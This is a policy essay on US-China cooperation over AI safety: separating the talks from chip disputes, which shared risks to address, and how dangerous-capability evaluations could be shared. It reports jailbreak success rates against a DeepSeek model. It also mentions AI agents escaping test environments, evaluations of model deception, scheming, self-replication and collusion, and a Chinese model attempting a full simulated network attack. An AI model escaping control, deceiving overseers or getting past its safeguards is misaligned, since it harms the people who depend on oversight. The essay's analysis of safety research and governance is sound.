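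There were other reasons to avoid a public dispute that week. China was hosting the summit and had a trade truce to protect, which runs only until 10 January 2027. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reported that American officials had indicated Trump would not bring up the scandal over Nvidia's former chief executive and an alleged Chinese spy. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal to strain relations again soon.

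November is decent evidence that leaders can discuss AI safety during a dispute over chips. It is much weaker evidence that their officials can keep doing so in the dialogue the two governments announced in September 2026, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls the AI Dialogue. No crisis over Taiwan tested the talks that month.

### Ways to protect the talks

The simplest way to protect AI safety talks is to hold them in a separate channel. Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic talks that already deal with them. MacCarthy and Schonander propose a ban on bargaining, which would also help because neither side could walk out accusing the other of failing to deliver a promised concession.

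The Trump administration has instead put much of this work in one department. Treasury Secretary Bessent and his staff prepared the May summit in Beijing, as Hass and Chan noted at the time, and the Treasury also handles trade. According to the Commerce Department, the Treasury wrote the November chip rule with the National Security Council. Four days after the rule came out, Bessent presented the Shenzhen understanding on military AI on television and said that competition would not affect it. In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he called for American laboratories to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models and described which chips China may buy.

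A Chinese official who hears about all three subjects from one man, Bessent, has little reason to treat AI safety as separate. But a cabinet secretary who handles all three can see when a new chip rule is about to disrupt a safety meeting, and may be able to delay one of them. Bessent could keep that role and still leave the safety meetings to people who don't work on trade.

Those people would ideally be technical staff. MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists in the main agencies of both countries to meet often and get to know one another's work. Kimmel says participants in some past talks recited national grievances, which specialists have less reason to do. In Geneva, the Foreign Ministry's head of North American affairs led the Chinese delegation, while officials responsible for technology led the American one.

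But specialists need institutional support. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that someone in each government must be able to evaluate models, define thresholds for concern and authorise the next steps. Otherwise the leaders' approval produces "a channel rather than a process". This is harder for the United States because its senior officials change with each administration.

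If the next session is already scheduled, a government that wants to stop the talks has to cancel it openly, whereas talks with no set date can lapse without anyone deciding to end them, as the Geneva dialogue did. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, wants the two governments to announce a working group and its meeting date at the same time.

Naval talks suggest how far fixed dates and specialist participants can protect talks from other disputes. Under a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, American and Soviet naval officers met every year to review dangerous encounters, and they kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had ended most other military contact. In 1998 the United States and China signed a looser maritime agreement that also provided for regular meetings of officers, but China cancelled those meetings in 2022. The formats were similar,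 but the Soviet navy wanted to make encounters with American ships safer, while China objected to American ships and aircraft operating near its coast at all.

Negotiators could add a clause saying that the talks continue in a crisis, or that a crisis brings the next meeting forward. Nobody could enforce it. In 2023, China's military did not answer a call from the American defence secretary, although a line for such calls existed. Still, the clause would make cancelling the talks a breach of a commitment as well as a sign of displeasure, and it would help officials who wanted to keep talking to argue for that at home. Beijing would probably refuse any wording that covered Taiwan, because suspending talks is one of its milder responses to disputes over the island. Washington might also want Beijing to keep that option if the alternatives are military. A clause that let ministers stay away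 while technical staff continued to exchange warnings would have better prospects.

Such a clause would mean more if the staff already knew each other. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries need to be in the habit of talking before anything urgent comes up. It was written just after the September summit in Washington, which ended without a formal AI agreement.

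Plans prepared in advance are meant instead to shorten the break when talks do stop. In the cases in the table where talks resumed, the gap lasted between three and twenty months. In May 2026 RAND published a report on contingency planning for AI cooperation. Its premise, as summarised in Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), is that keeping open the option of working with China later serves American interests. American officials could draft an agenda, settle which facts they may disclose and choose the staff who would attend, all without Beijing's agreement, so the trust threshold for such planning is zero. If an AI accident then made both governments willing to talk, the American side could begin within days.

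### Chips in exchange for safety

Some statesmen have opposed delinking in principle. Soon after taking office in 1969, Richard Nixon told his senior officials that Soviet leaders could not expect the benefits of cooperation in one area while seeking advantage from confrontation in another. Wang Yi made a similar point to Kerry half a century later. On AI, Washington's obvious lever is chips. Washington could license more exports, or let Chinese companies rent more computing power, if China agreed to have its strongest models tested before release. Without such an offer, the argument goes, American negotiators are asking Beijing for restraint and giving it no reason to agree.

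Bargains that span several subjects sometimes work. Around the Busan meeting in 2025, China suspended new controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic products require. The United States suspended a rule that extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and halved its fentanyl tariff.

Trading chips for safety commitments would be harder. A chip in a Chinese data centre would keep working if China later abandoned its commitments, so the United States would risk losing a great deal. Rented computing power is better suited to a bargain because the owner can cut it off. It is also unclear how much Beijing would concede for the chips on offer. Bessent says Chinese companies have placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, and the administration shows no sign of offering better ones.

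Linkage would also lead each country to bargain over things it should do for its own protection. If Chinese officials expected chips in return for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, they would have a reason to hold back tests they might otherwise have required. And if safety commitments were made in exchange for chips, every new chip rule would be a reason to drop them. Under such a bargain, the rule of 16 November might well have ended the safety work three days before the presidents met.

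The argument for linkage is stronger when the talks concern limits on the most powerful systems, because each government would be giving up something it values and the other may have to offer something in return. Exchanging accident reports requires no such compensation, so tying it to chips would risk a good deal for little benefit.

Nixon benefited from the Soviet Union's willingness to keep arms control separate from the Vietnam War. In May 1972, two weeks before a summit in Moscow, he ordered the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, while Soviet ships were using them. The Soviet leaders protested but received him anyway, and the two sides signed their first treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement on nuclear missiles. The Soviet leaders had not promised to keep the subjects apart, but did so because they wanted the agreements.

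## Which dangers do both governments want reduced?

Soviet leaders protected arms control in 1972. American and Chinese officials will protect AI talks in the same way only if the talks concern something both governments want. Many advocates of cooperation therefore propose limiting it to catastrophic risks that would hurt both countries, and leaving out censorship, bias and market share.

In *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Christina Knight and Scott Singer argue that someone in any country could use an AI model to engineer a pathogen or attack a power grid, so neither government benefits from a race in which a model from either country could cause a catastrophe anywhere. They think the two governments can agree on a few severe dangers that plainly threaten both, then discuss how to look for them without revealing what they find. Under their proposal,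 the governments would also discuss safeguards that work outside the model, such as content filters and limits on use, but not methods that require access to a model's inner workings, because those could help a rival build better models.

Part of their evidence is American government research on R1-0528, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. Common jailbreaks, tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, got harmful answers from it 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American models. The researchers worked for one of the two rivals, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, but bias alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. The gap is also a difficulty for Knight and Singer, because China would have to do most of the new work if its safeguards are much weaker. They accept this and say that Beijing must invest in technical capacity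 to make cooperation worthwhile.

Gene editing is a hopeful precedent. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. The Chinese government first hailed the work, then punished him after scientists abroad protested. It later outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind, and many of its rules now resemble European and North American ones, at least on paper. But China gave up very little, since edited babies offered it no military advantage and the scandal embarrassed its scientists. It would give up far more by holding back its best open-weight models.

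The official dialogue has a much wider remit than Knight and Singer want. In September 2026 both governments said they would exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of the technology, in announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The sentences that set up the dialogue mention no particular danger. The American title does not narrow the subject either, because Trump uses its term "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the presidents had agreed to prevent the "misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). That phrase could cover both cheating in exams and biological weapons.

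### What the two countries' documents have in common

One way to find common ground is to compare what each country writes for its own officials and companies. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) does this with 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024, including regulations, technical standards and company papers. The researchers read them in the original languages and left out international declarations, which governments write partly for foreign readers. They labelled 430 passages by the risks or forms of governance discussed. Two researchers then separately graded the overlap on each subject and settled their differences by discussion. They calculated no formal measure of agreement between coders, so the grades are informed judgments.

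| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; systems are unreliable | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; failure in unusual conditions; systems that nobody can explain | Testing; outside audits; licensing; watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Liability; disclosure of information; controls on chips and data |

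The strongest agreement is on the quality of ordinary products rather than on catastrophic risks. Among dangerous capabilities, Siddiqui and colleagues found fairly strong agreement on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but much less on AI that persuades people or escapes human control. They recommend that governments discuss the capabilities that affect national security and leave product safety to technical standards bodies.

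American policy has changed since Siddiqui and colleagues finished their study. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded in January 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge the problem but expect some continuity, especially in export controls, work on standards and a limited willingness to negotiate with Beijing. Still, their grades compare Chinese documents with an American policy that is no longer in force, so the grades cannot show how much the two governments agree on now.

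The gap between the two governments on catastrophic risk may have narrowed since then. Knight and Singer report that China warned in its revised safety framework of September 2025 that AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop and might replicate itself beyond human control. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

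Similar wording can also hide opposed interests. Documents from both countries stress protecting model parameters from theft, but each government has reason to suspect the other of trying to steal them. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest starting with defenses against criminal and other non-state hackers, whom both governments would like to keep out.

### What former negotiators think is possible

Kimmel took some of the twelve topics in the September 2026 survey from the paper by Siddiqui and colleagues, and others from news coverage of the planned dialogue. The seven former American officials had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. They and the six Track II participants rated each topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that a government dialogue would make meaningful progress, and value meant the topic's importance for reducing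 serious risks from advanced AI.

The officials put only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software, which is code that anyone can inspect and reuse. The Track II participants, who were more hopeful, also considered the topics more urgent.

Four topics led when Kimmel combined feasibility with value:

- AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
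- biosecurity controls on AI models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- renewed talks on nuclear risk

Software repair is not on this list, presumably because respondents thought it less important. The list does include the topics on weapons and non-state actors, even though the officials gave them at most an even chance.

Seven officials are too few to support a ranking of the topics. If their ratings of a topic typically varied by one point, the usual margin of error on their average would be about 0.9 points either way, on a scale only four points long. The difference between a topic at 55% and one at 45% could easily be chance. This calculation also understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that Kimmel chose the officials at random. They were professional contacts, and may have based their ratings on the same failed meetings. None of them was Chinese, so the survey doesn't show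 what Beijing considers feasible. It also doesn't independently confirm the findings of Siddiqui and colleagues, because it took topics from them.

The survey is still useful as a shortlist from people who have tried to negotiate with China, but Kimmel's explanation of the results deserves more weight than the scores. Kimmel argues that the topics concerning weapons and non-state actors scored well because specialists can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests generally align.

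### Terrorists and weapons of mass destruction

Neither Washington nor Beijing wants AI to help terrorists make biological weapons, and a contagious pathogen released in one country would soon reach the other. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a rooftop in Tokyo. The cult had money and trained scientists, but nobody died because it used a harmless strain meant for animal vaccines. A capable AI model might have pointed out the mistake. Chinese researchers see the danger too. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab evaluated 18 models and found biological and chemical risks in most of them, according to Knight and Singer.

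However, the two governments have not always meant the same thing by this risk. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a Chinese state-linked institute tested models for answers about hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same category as gambling and pornography. Such a test shows whether a model produces forbidden text, whereas the American documents focus on how much easier a model makes it to build a weapon than an internet search would. A model could refuse every question containing a banned word and still guide a patient user through most of the work of building one. A Chinese standards committee also mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 text, but removed the reference from a later draft.

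Interests diverge further over open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor their best models for dangerous requests, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot, and users can remove its safeguards. A joint promise to monitor for biological misuse would therefore require little change from the leading American companies, but it would make it harder for several Chinese companies to compete by releasing open-weight models.

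The two governments would also disagree about who is a terrorist. In 2020 Washington removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur group, from one of its terrorism lists, and Beijing objected strongly. Officials could avoid that quarrel by exchanging information about methods of misuse without naming suspects.

### Nuclear command and other military decisions

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such agreement between the two countries, and China had until then resisted making that commitment publicly, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The Biden administration had set a similar rule for itself in a memorandum the month before, so the agreement required nothing new of it.

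Both governments want to avoid a nuclear war started by a software error. Outsiders cannot check whether either keeps the promise not to let a machine launch its nuclear missiles, but neither would gain much by secretly breaking it.

However, the agreement covers only the final decision and leaves both militaries free to use AI to interpret satellite data or recommend a response. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more. If an AI system had classified the attack as almost certainly real and Petrov's superiors had launched in response, humans would still have made the final decision.

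Broader nuclear talks would face more resistance. Kimmel thinks China is racing for nuclear parity and does not want to negotiate limits while it is behind. The presidents have adopted the phrase "strategic stability" to describe their relationship, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out that the two countries define it differently. American arms-control specialists usually mean that neither nuclear power has reason to strike first, while Xi uses the phrase for relations as a whole, including trade.

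Two years after Lima, Trump and Xi reached the understanding on military AI in Shenzhen. Bessent described it in more than one way in a television interview the next day, which AsiaOne reported. China's account of the meeting differs from his descriptions. The state news agency Xinhua gave that account, and its English report appears in Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

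| Statement | What it covers | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Use of nuclear weapons | Make the decision |
| Bessent's broader wording, November 2026 | "any military decisions" that AI makes | Always be involved |
| Bessent's narrower wording, November 2026 | "major military actions" | Prevent AI from acting autonomously |
| Xinhua's English report, November 2026 | AI in general | Keep it under human control |

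Bessent's broader wording would cover a small drone that picks its own target, but his narrower wording probably would not. Requiring a person to be involved is also weaker than requiring a person to make the decision, because an officer who approved a hundred AI-selected targets in a minute would be involved in all hundred strikes.

The Xinhua report does not mention military decisions. It attributes the line about human control to Xi, as a goal the two countries should work towards rather than an agreement. This is compatible with what Bessent said but does not confirm it, though other Chinese statements may go further. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained by late November how the understanding would work. The 2024 agreement remains the firmer commitment until the two governments publish a common text.

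Governments would also be more tempted to cheat on rules about conventional weapons. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, so a drone that can act alone has an advantage in a war over Taiwan. Both militaries therefore have reason to prefer a vague rule.

### Cyberattacks

American and Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies rely on much of the same software, so a flaw in it exposes both countries. In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that runs on servers worldwide, and reported it to the volunteers who maintain it. Their fix protected users in both countries. China's industry ministry nevertheless suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

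Both governments gain when someone repairs shared software, but each would like to hear about the flaws first, because it could then protect its own networks or break into someone else's before the repair arrives. American agencies keep some flaws secret so they can exploit them. The National Security Agency kept one in Microsoft Windows secret for years, and warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the agency's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft issued a repair in March 2017, and hackers published the tool the next month. Attackers then used it against unrepaired computers in the WannaCry worm, which disrupted British hospitals and Chinese petrol stations.

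AI makes software flaws easier to find and exploit, so governments have more to gain from cooperating on repairs but are also more tempted to keep the flaws secret. Siddiqui and colleagues found that documents in both countries recognise that AI can help attackers and propose using it for defence. The former officials who thought cooperation on software repair was feasible were probably right to choose something so limited. Kimmel expects a statement of principles to help but warns that the repairs themselves would require close cooperation.

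Cooperation against state hacking is far less promising, because each government spies on the other and expects to continue. Bessent argues that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If he is right, Chinese AI is part of the cyber danger, and a joint programme that improved it would make Americans less safe. Negotiators could avoid this problem by limiting cooperation to defending against criminal attacks and protecting software that both countries use.

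### Loss of control

People lose control of an AI system when it acts against their wishes and they cannot stop it, for example because it has copied itself to other computers. A system that obeyed nobody would threaten the Communist Party's authority as much as American security. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Wang Yi said in October 2026 that AI development should remain under human control. At an earlier Track II meeting in Beijing, scientists from both countries said that AI should not replicate autonomously or deceive regulators. Kimmel notes that AI agents have escaped test environments and hacked other companies, which makes the danger less hypothetical than it was.

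But the governments disagree about the remedy. Wang called for jointly discussed "globally applicable rules and standards". Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September he had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

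China supports global rules but may not accept strict ones. Kimmel discusses *Plan A*, a scenario in which the two countries declare their compute and pause AI training by 2029. Kimmel thinks Beijing is reluctant to offer the openness that arms control requires and may see such a deal as a covert way to contain China's rise. A government that sincerely fears losing control of AI may still refuse a pause that would leave it permanently behind.

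A company whose AI agents escape may lose money, data and customers, so it has reason to study containment whatever its foreign rivals do. Researchers could compare what they learn without agreeing to slow down. That would help with accidents that developers already want to prevent, but it would not stop two governments from taking greater risks because each feared the other's lead.

### Who is exposed and who pays

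Two countries can face the same danger but differ in how much they want to reduce it. In June 2026, Bessent said that America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). An official who ranks the dangers that way may reject a measure that makes a pandemic less likely if it also narrows the American lead. A government may also believe it is less exposed than its rival, or hope that its rival will pay for protection that benefits both.

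How much this matters depends on the kind of protection. Suppose a terrorist will use whichever country's models have the weaker safeguards. Safeguards then prevent the attack only if both countries have them. If they cost each government 3 and preventing the attack is worth 5 to each, each gains 2 when both comply. A government that complies alone loses 3, so the trust threshold is 3/(2 + 3), or 60%. Neither government gains by relying on the other's safeguards instead of adopting its own, because the attack would then go ahead.

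Unequal exposure is a bigger problem in this case. If Chinese officials thought strict policing made an attack on China less likely, they might value prevention at only 3.5, which would lower their gain to 0.5 and raise their threshold to 86%. If they valued it below 3, no amount of trust would be enough. Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans and led China to impose lockdowns for almost three years, so both governments should doubt that they would be spared. But governments act on how exposed they believe they are, so scientists who compared their estimates of the biological danger might do more for an agreement than diplomats who declared the danger shared.

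Repairs to open-source software are different because one country's work can protect both. If a repair costs 3 and is worth 5 to each country, each would rather the other paid. But if nobody else acts, either country would still gain 2 by paying for the repair itself. Free-riding would therefore delay the repair and cause resentment, but it wouldn't leave the flaw open permanently.

The objection is most damaging when each country's effort helps both countries but takes more from the country making it than it gives back. Slowing work on the most powerful systems may be an example. If a government loses 3 points by slowing down and each country gains 2 points in safety as a result, each gains 1 point overall when both slow down. A government that carries on while its rival slows down gains 2, so both are tempted to carry on, however much they fear the result.

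For biological misuse, American companies could lower the cost to China, the more reluctant side, by sharing the filters they place around their own models with Chinese developers for free. If this cut China's cost from 3 to 1, its threshold would fall from 86% to about 29%, even if it still valued prevention at only 3.5. Chinese companies would want to inspect the software for backdoors first. The filters would help mainly with models that companies run on their own computers, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filters.

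## Can the two sides share safety tests without sharing capabilities?

Developers and governments find out which models need filters by running dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help with serious harm such as making a biological weapon. American and Chinese testers would learn something by comparing notes, and Treasury Secretary Bessent expects them to do so. But a good test of a model's capabilities also gives developers some guidance on how to increase them.

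### How the tests work

A tester starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and where they would get stuck without help. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) contains a well-documented Chinese example. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, ran the lab's biological tests. Its threat model covered four kinds of attacker, from novices working at home to organisations with hundreds of researchers. Concordia AI assumed that an AI model could help them mainly by explaining expert science and working out why a laboratory procedure failed.

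Testers then need questions that stand in for that kind of help. Concordia used sets that other researchers had published. In one, the model had to find a serious error planted in an ordinary laboratory procedure. Another had 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, and others consisted of dangerous requests that a model should refuse.

A model's test score depends partly on elicitation, the techniques testers use to draw out its full ability. Testers may reword a question, let the model reason at length, give it software tools or train it further on similar tasks. A determined attacker would try the same things, so a test with little elicitation understates the danger. Even small changes can affect scores. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, reported in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the open-weight model's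 mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a short prompt from Z.AI about how to lay out the answer.

A model's score means little without experts' scores to compare it with. Experts found 38.4% of the planted errors, while OpenAI's o4-mini found 45.1%. On a second set of troubleshooting questions, experts got 79% right and the best model, DeepSeek's R1, got 76.9%.

The last element is a threshold, a result that obliges the developer to act. Shanghai AI Lab has two. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and one that crosses the red line should not be developed or released further until the risk is reduced. For laboratory troubleshooting, the lab set the yellow line at the experts' average error rate on the two tests, 41.3%. The lab found that o4-mini came closest, with an average error rate of 45%. About four more correct answers per hundred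 would have put it over the line, and the lab acknowledges that stronger elicitation might have pushed the best models over.

Crossing such a line would not prove that a model could help a terrorist. The lab notes that earlier models did well on the multiple-choice questions but gave people no significant advantage over an internet search. A more direct test would give volunteers a laboratory task and compare those with a model to those without one, but the lab did not run such a trial.

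### Four risks and four kinds of cooperation

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to identify which safety work rivals can share. It identifies four risks of joint work. Such work could advance the frontier, making AI more capable everywhere, including at harmful tasks. It could help the rival more than the leading country, narrowing the lead. It could expose secrets, since studying how AI might attack a country's power grid may require describing the grid. It could also allow sabotage, for example if one partner hid a backdoor in software that both would use.

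Bucknall and colleagues then grade four areas of work against each risk:

| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives openings for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
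| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification research develops ways of checking claims, such as a company's statement of how much compute it used. It is well suited to cooperation because it mostly confirms what a party has already said, which teaches a rival little about building better models. Protocols are best suited, since they record what both sides already know, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Their weakness is political, because governments and companies have used international standards to favour themselves, though Bucknall and colleagues regard Chinese misuse of the process as the exception.

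Shared computers and software for safety research can easily serve other purposes. Sharing evaluations is also difficult, because the methods testers use to elicit a model's abilities can make the model more useful. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A tester who shared a similar but unpublished technique would be giving the other side a way to improve its models. A test also gives a developer who wants a dangerous ability a way to measure progress towards it. If the two sides test a model together, the visiting testers may need privileged access to it.

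These grades are the researchers' judgments. The researchers did not try to estimate the benefits of each kind of work, so a low risk grade does not show that the work is worth doing. They graded no area above moderate on any risk, and the paper says its ranking is no reason to avoid infrastructure or evaluations.

Bucknall and colleagues' advice on evaluations is less helpful than their grades. They suggest that rivals concentrate on less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. That would keep secrets safe, but it would mainly address everyday harms. The two governments have the most reason to cooperate on tests for biological weapons and cyberattack risks, which are also the most sensitive.

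### A biological test in seven layers

The two sides could divide an evaluation into layers and decide separately whether to share each one. A test for biological misuse has at least seven layers, and sharing some would reveal much more than sharing others.

| Layer | Example | What a rival learns | Safe to exchange? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What counts as a "novice" | Almost nothing | Yes |
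| Report format | A space to record which safeguards were on | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Test software | A program that puts questions to a model and logs the answers | How to run a test, but not what to ask | Yes, if both sides can inspect the code |
| Thresholds | "Finds errors as well as an expert" | What risk the other side tolerates | Yes, in general terms |
| Scores | The share of dangerous requests that a model refuses | Where the model is weak | In broad bands, or after repairs |
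| Elicitation methods | Prompts and extra training that raise scores | How to get more out of any model | Only the amount of effort |
| Hazardous questions | Questions and answers about making a weapon | Which knowledge an attacker needs | No |

Under Bucknall and colleagues' grading, vocabulary, report formats and thresholds would count as protocols. Only the last three layers carry the risks that make evaluations difficult.

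Agreeing on vocabulary would remove misunderstandings like the one over what Chinese testers meant by "content security". A common report format is also important because results can depend heavily on the test setting. In the Shanghai tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 95.6% of one set of dangerous biological requests when it reasoned at length before answering, but only 67.9% when it did not. An official who saw one of those figures without the setting could badly misjudge the model.

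Chinese and American testers already use the same software, a free program called Inspect that the British government's AI Security Institute publishes. Shanghai AI Lab used it for the biological tests, and CAISI adapted a hacking test to run on it. Each institution runs it on its own machines and can search the code for backdoors, so neither has to trust the other. The more serious risks of sharing infrastructure come from things like a jointly run computing centre.

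Sharing thresholds reveals little about capabilities, but thresholds can determine which companies may sell which models. In November 2026, Concordia and Z.AI published guidance for developers of the most capable open-weight models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that such models need more cautious triggers because developers lose control of them once they are released.

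One of Shanghai AI Lab's own thresholds illustrates their point. For hazardous biological knowledge, the lab averages how little a model knows with how often it refuses dangerous requests, and a model must score about 55% to stay on the safe side of the threshold. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, scores about 64%, largely because it refuses so often. If someone removed its refusals entirely, it would score about 20%. A threshold that ignored refusals would be more accurate, but it would be hardest on companies that release their weights, and the leading ones are Chinese. It is therefore encouraging that Z.AI helped write the guidance, though the guidance does not commit the company to withholding a model.

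Attackers can use test scores to find weak models, such as those with low refusal rates, so a developer needs time to fix a fault before anyone announces it. A rival could also use scores for unreleased models to judge how far ahead the other side is. Testers could reduce both problems by reporting only whether a model crossed a set threshold.

Beijing would learn more than Washington from exchanging scores, because American testers already have fuller access to the other side's models. CAISI downloaded the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers without needing anyone's permission. It found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. Chinese testers can't do the same with the best American models, whose parameters are private. For the 2025 tests, Shanghai AI Lab used the companies'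 ordinary paid services, while CAISI measured the full abilities of leading American models with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. This imbalance may change, since *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed.

Elicitation poses the hardest choice. If American testers taught Chinese developers to test more thoroughly, the developers might find a dangerous ability before releasing a model, which would make Americans safer. But the developers could also use what they learned to build better products, and an attacker who obtained the methods could use them too. As a partial answer, testers could describe their effort but withhold their methods. They could state how many weeks they spent, whether they trained the model further and how much its score rose as a result. Readers could then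 judge how far to trust a low score.

Each country should keep its most hazardous test questions to itself. CAISI keeps its biological questions private and reports only how often, and in how much detail, a model answers them. The public multiple-choice set excludes the most sensitive items, which were removed before release. Shanghai AI Lab lists as a limitation that it had no access to more hazardous private tests, including one on virology. This lack of access matters because all 18 models beat the human experts on the public set, so it no longer separates the more dangerous models from the rest.

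Engineers may eventually get round this problem with a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment in which one party could put questions to another party's model without either seeing the other's secrets. Bucknall and colleagues cite an early version from OpenMined, a non-profit. CAISI has since signed a research agreement with OpenMined, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Each government would still need proof that the enclave's results were genuine.

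### Who tests with whom

Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 exercise is the best evidence that Chinese testers take catastrophic risks seriously. It covered nine American models, eight Chinese and one French, in seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception and scheming by the model
- uncontrolled AI research
- self-replication
- collusion between AI agents

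No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, but none did for cyberattacks or uncontrolled research. On biological and chemical weapons, the lab said only that it could not rule out that most models had crossed it, a more cautious claim than Knight and Singer's summary.

Those models are long out of date. Shanghai AI Lab's update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covers five areas but not biology. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led work on a separate set of tests, described in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

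Government institutes already test models together through an international network that began in November 2024 without China. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that, after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network took a new name that stresses measurement instead of safety. Its members had run two joint exercises by February 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes the third, which included Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but not the United States.

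The third exercise tested AI agents, meaning models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of personal information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. In Singapore's part, two models attempted tasks in nine languages, including Mandarin. Two other models assessed whether the agents had behaved safely, and people then checked those assessments. Most tasks came from public collections, and the tools only simulated their effects, so the agents could not steal real money.

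Seah and colleagues identify the models in that part only by letter, because the aim was to improve the methods, not to rank products. Rivals could copy all of these precautions. But the exercise shows that the format works for fraud, an everyday harm, among network members who are mostly on good terms, not that the US and China could use it to test for biological weapons risks.

The closest the US and China have come to a joint safety test is an American and British test of a Chinese model. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to release the parameters. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once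 in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. These results are useful, but Chinese officials who already think Americans use safety to restrict Chinese companies may see the test as scrutiny that only China has to accept.

### The precedent of the nuclear lock

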